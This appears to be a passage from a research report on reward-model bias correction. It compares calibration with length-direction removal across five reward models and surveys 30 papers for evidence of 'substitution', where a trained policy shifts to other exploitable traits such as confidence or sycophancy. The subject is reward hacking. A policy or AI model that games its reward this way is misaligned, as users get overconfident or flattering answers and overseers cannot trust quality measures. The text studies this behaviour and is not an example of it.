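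| Reward model | Length correlation within prompts, original | Length correlation within prompts, calibrated | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
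| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but slightly raised it, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt. The second result matters more because the reward model is only used to choose between such answers. Four of the five calibrated models now favoured shorter answers.

Pooling can produce this result when prompts differ. Suppose answers to essay questions are long and score about 2, answers to factual questions are short and score about 0, and length makes no difference within either kind. The pooled scores rise with length, so calibration subtracts more from longer answers. If two answers to the same prompt had equal scores before calibration, the shorter one now scores higher.

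The effects on quality were small and mixed. Calibration clearly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. It reduced average accuracy on school maths problems from 62.1% to 61.2%, and one model lost 3.6 points. Removing the length direction did better on four of the five reward models and worst of all on the fifth. The researchers used calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each model, and they didn't measure confidence or sycophancy here, so they can't say whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution. The length-controlled win rate is also imperfect, since telling one model to write at different lengths can move its score between 23% and 29%.

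Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including the two corrections they had re-evaluated themselves. Another of the five was a length penalty for DPO by Park and colleagues (2024). With the penalty, the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting, though they described the drop as not statistically significant. Twelve more works reported better policies but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality or couldn't separate it from other changes. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

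No published correction came with enough evidence to show that it worked, though many may have. That standard is demanding, and the direct evidence for substitution in a chat model comes mainly from one experiment with one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The experiment also used TriviaQA accuracy as its measure of true quality, with a language model grading the answers.

Someone must also decide which traits to track and which are unwanted. Confidence is unwanted when it hides errors, but a user may reasonably prefer a direct answer when the model is right. The test compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on medical questions and equally underconfident on history. A certificate also covers only the listed traits, so a developer who finds no change in length, confidence or sycophancy still doesn't know whether the policy now uses more bold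 text.
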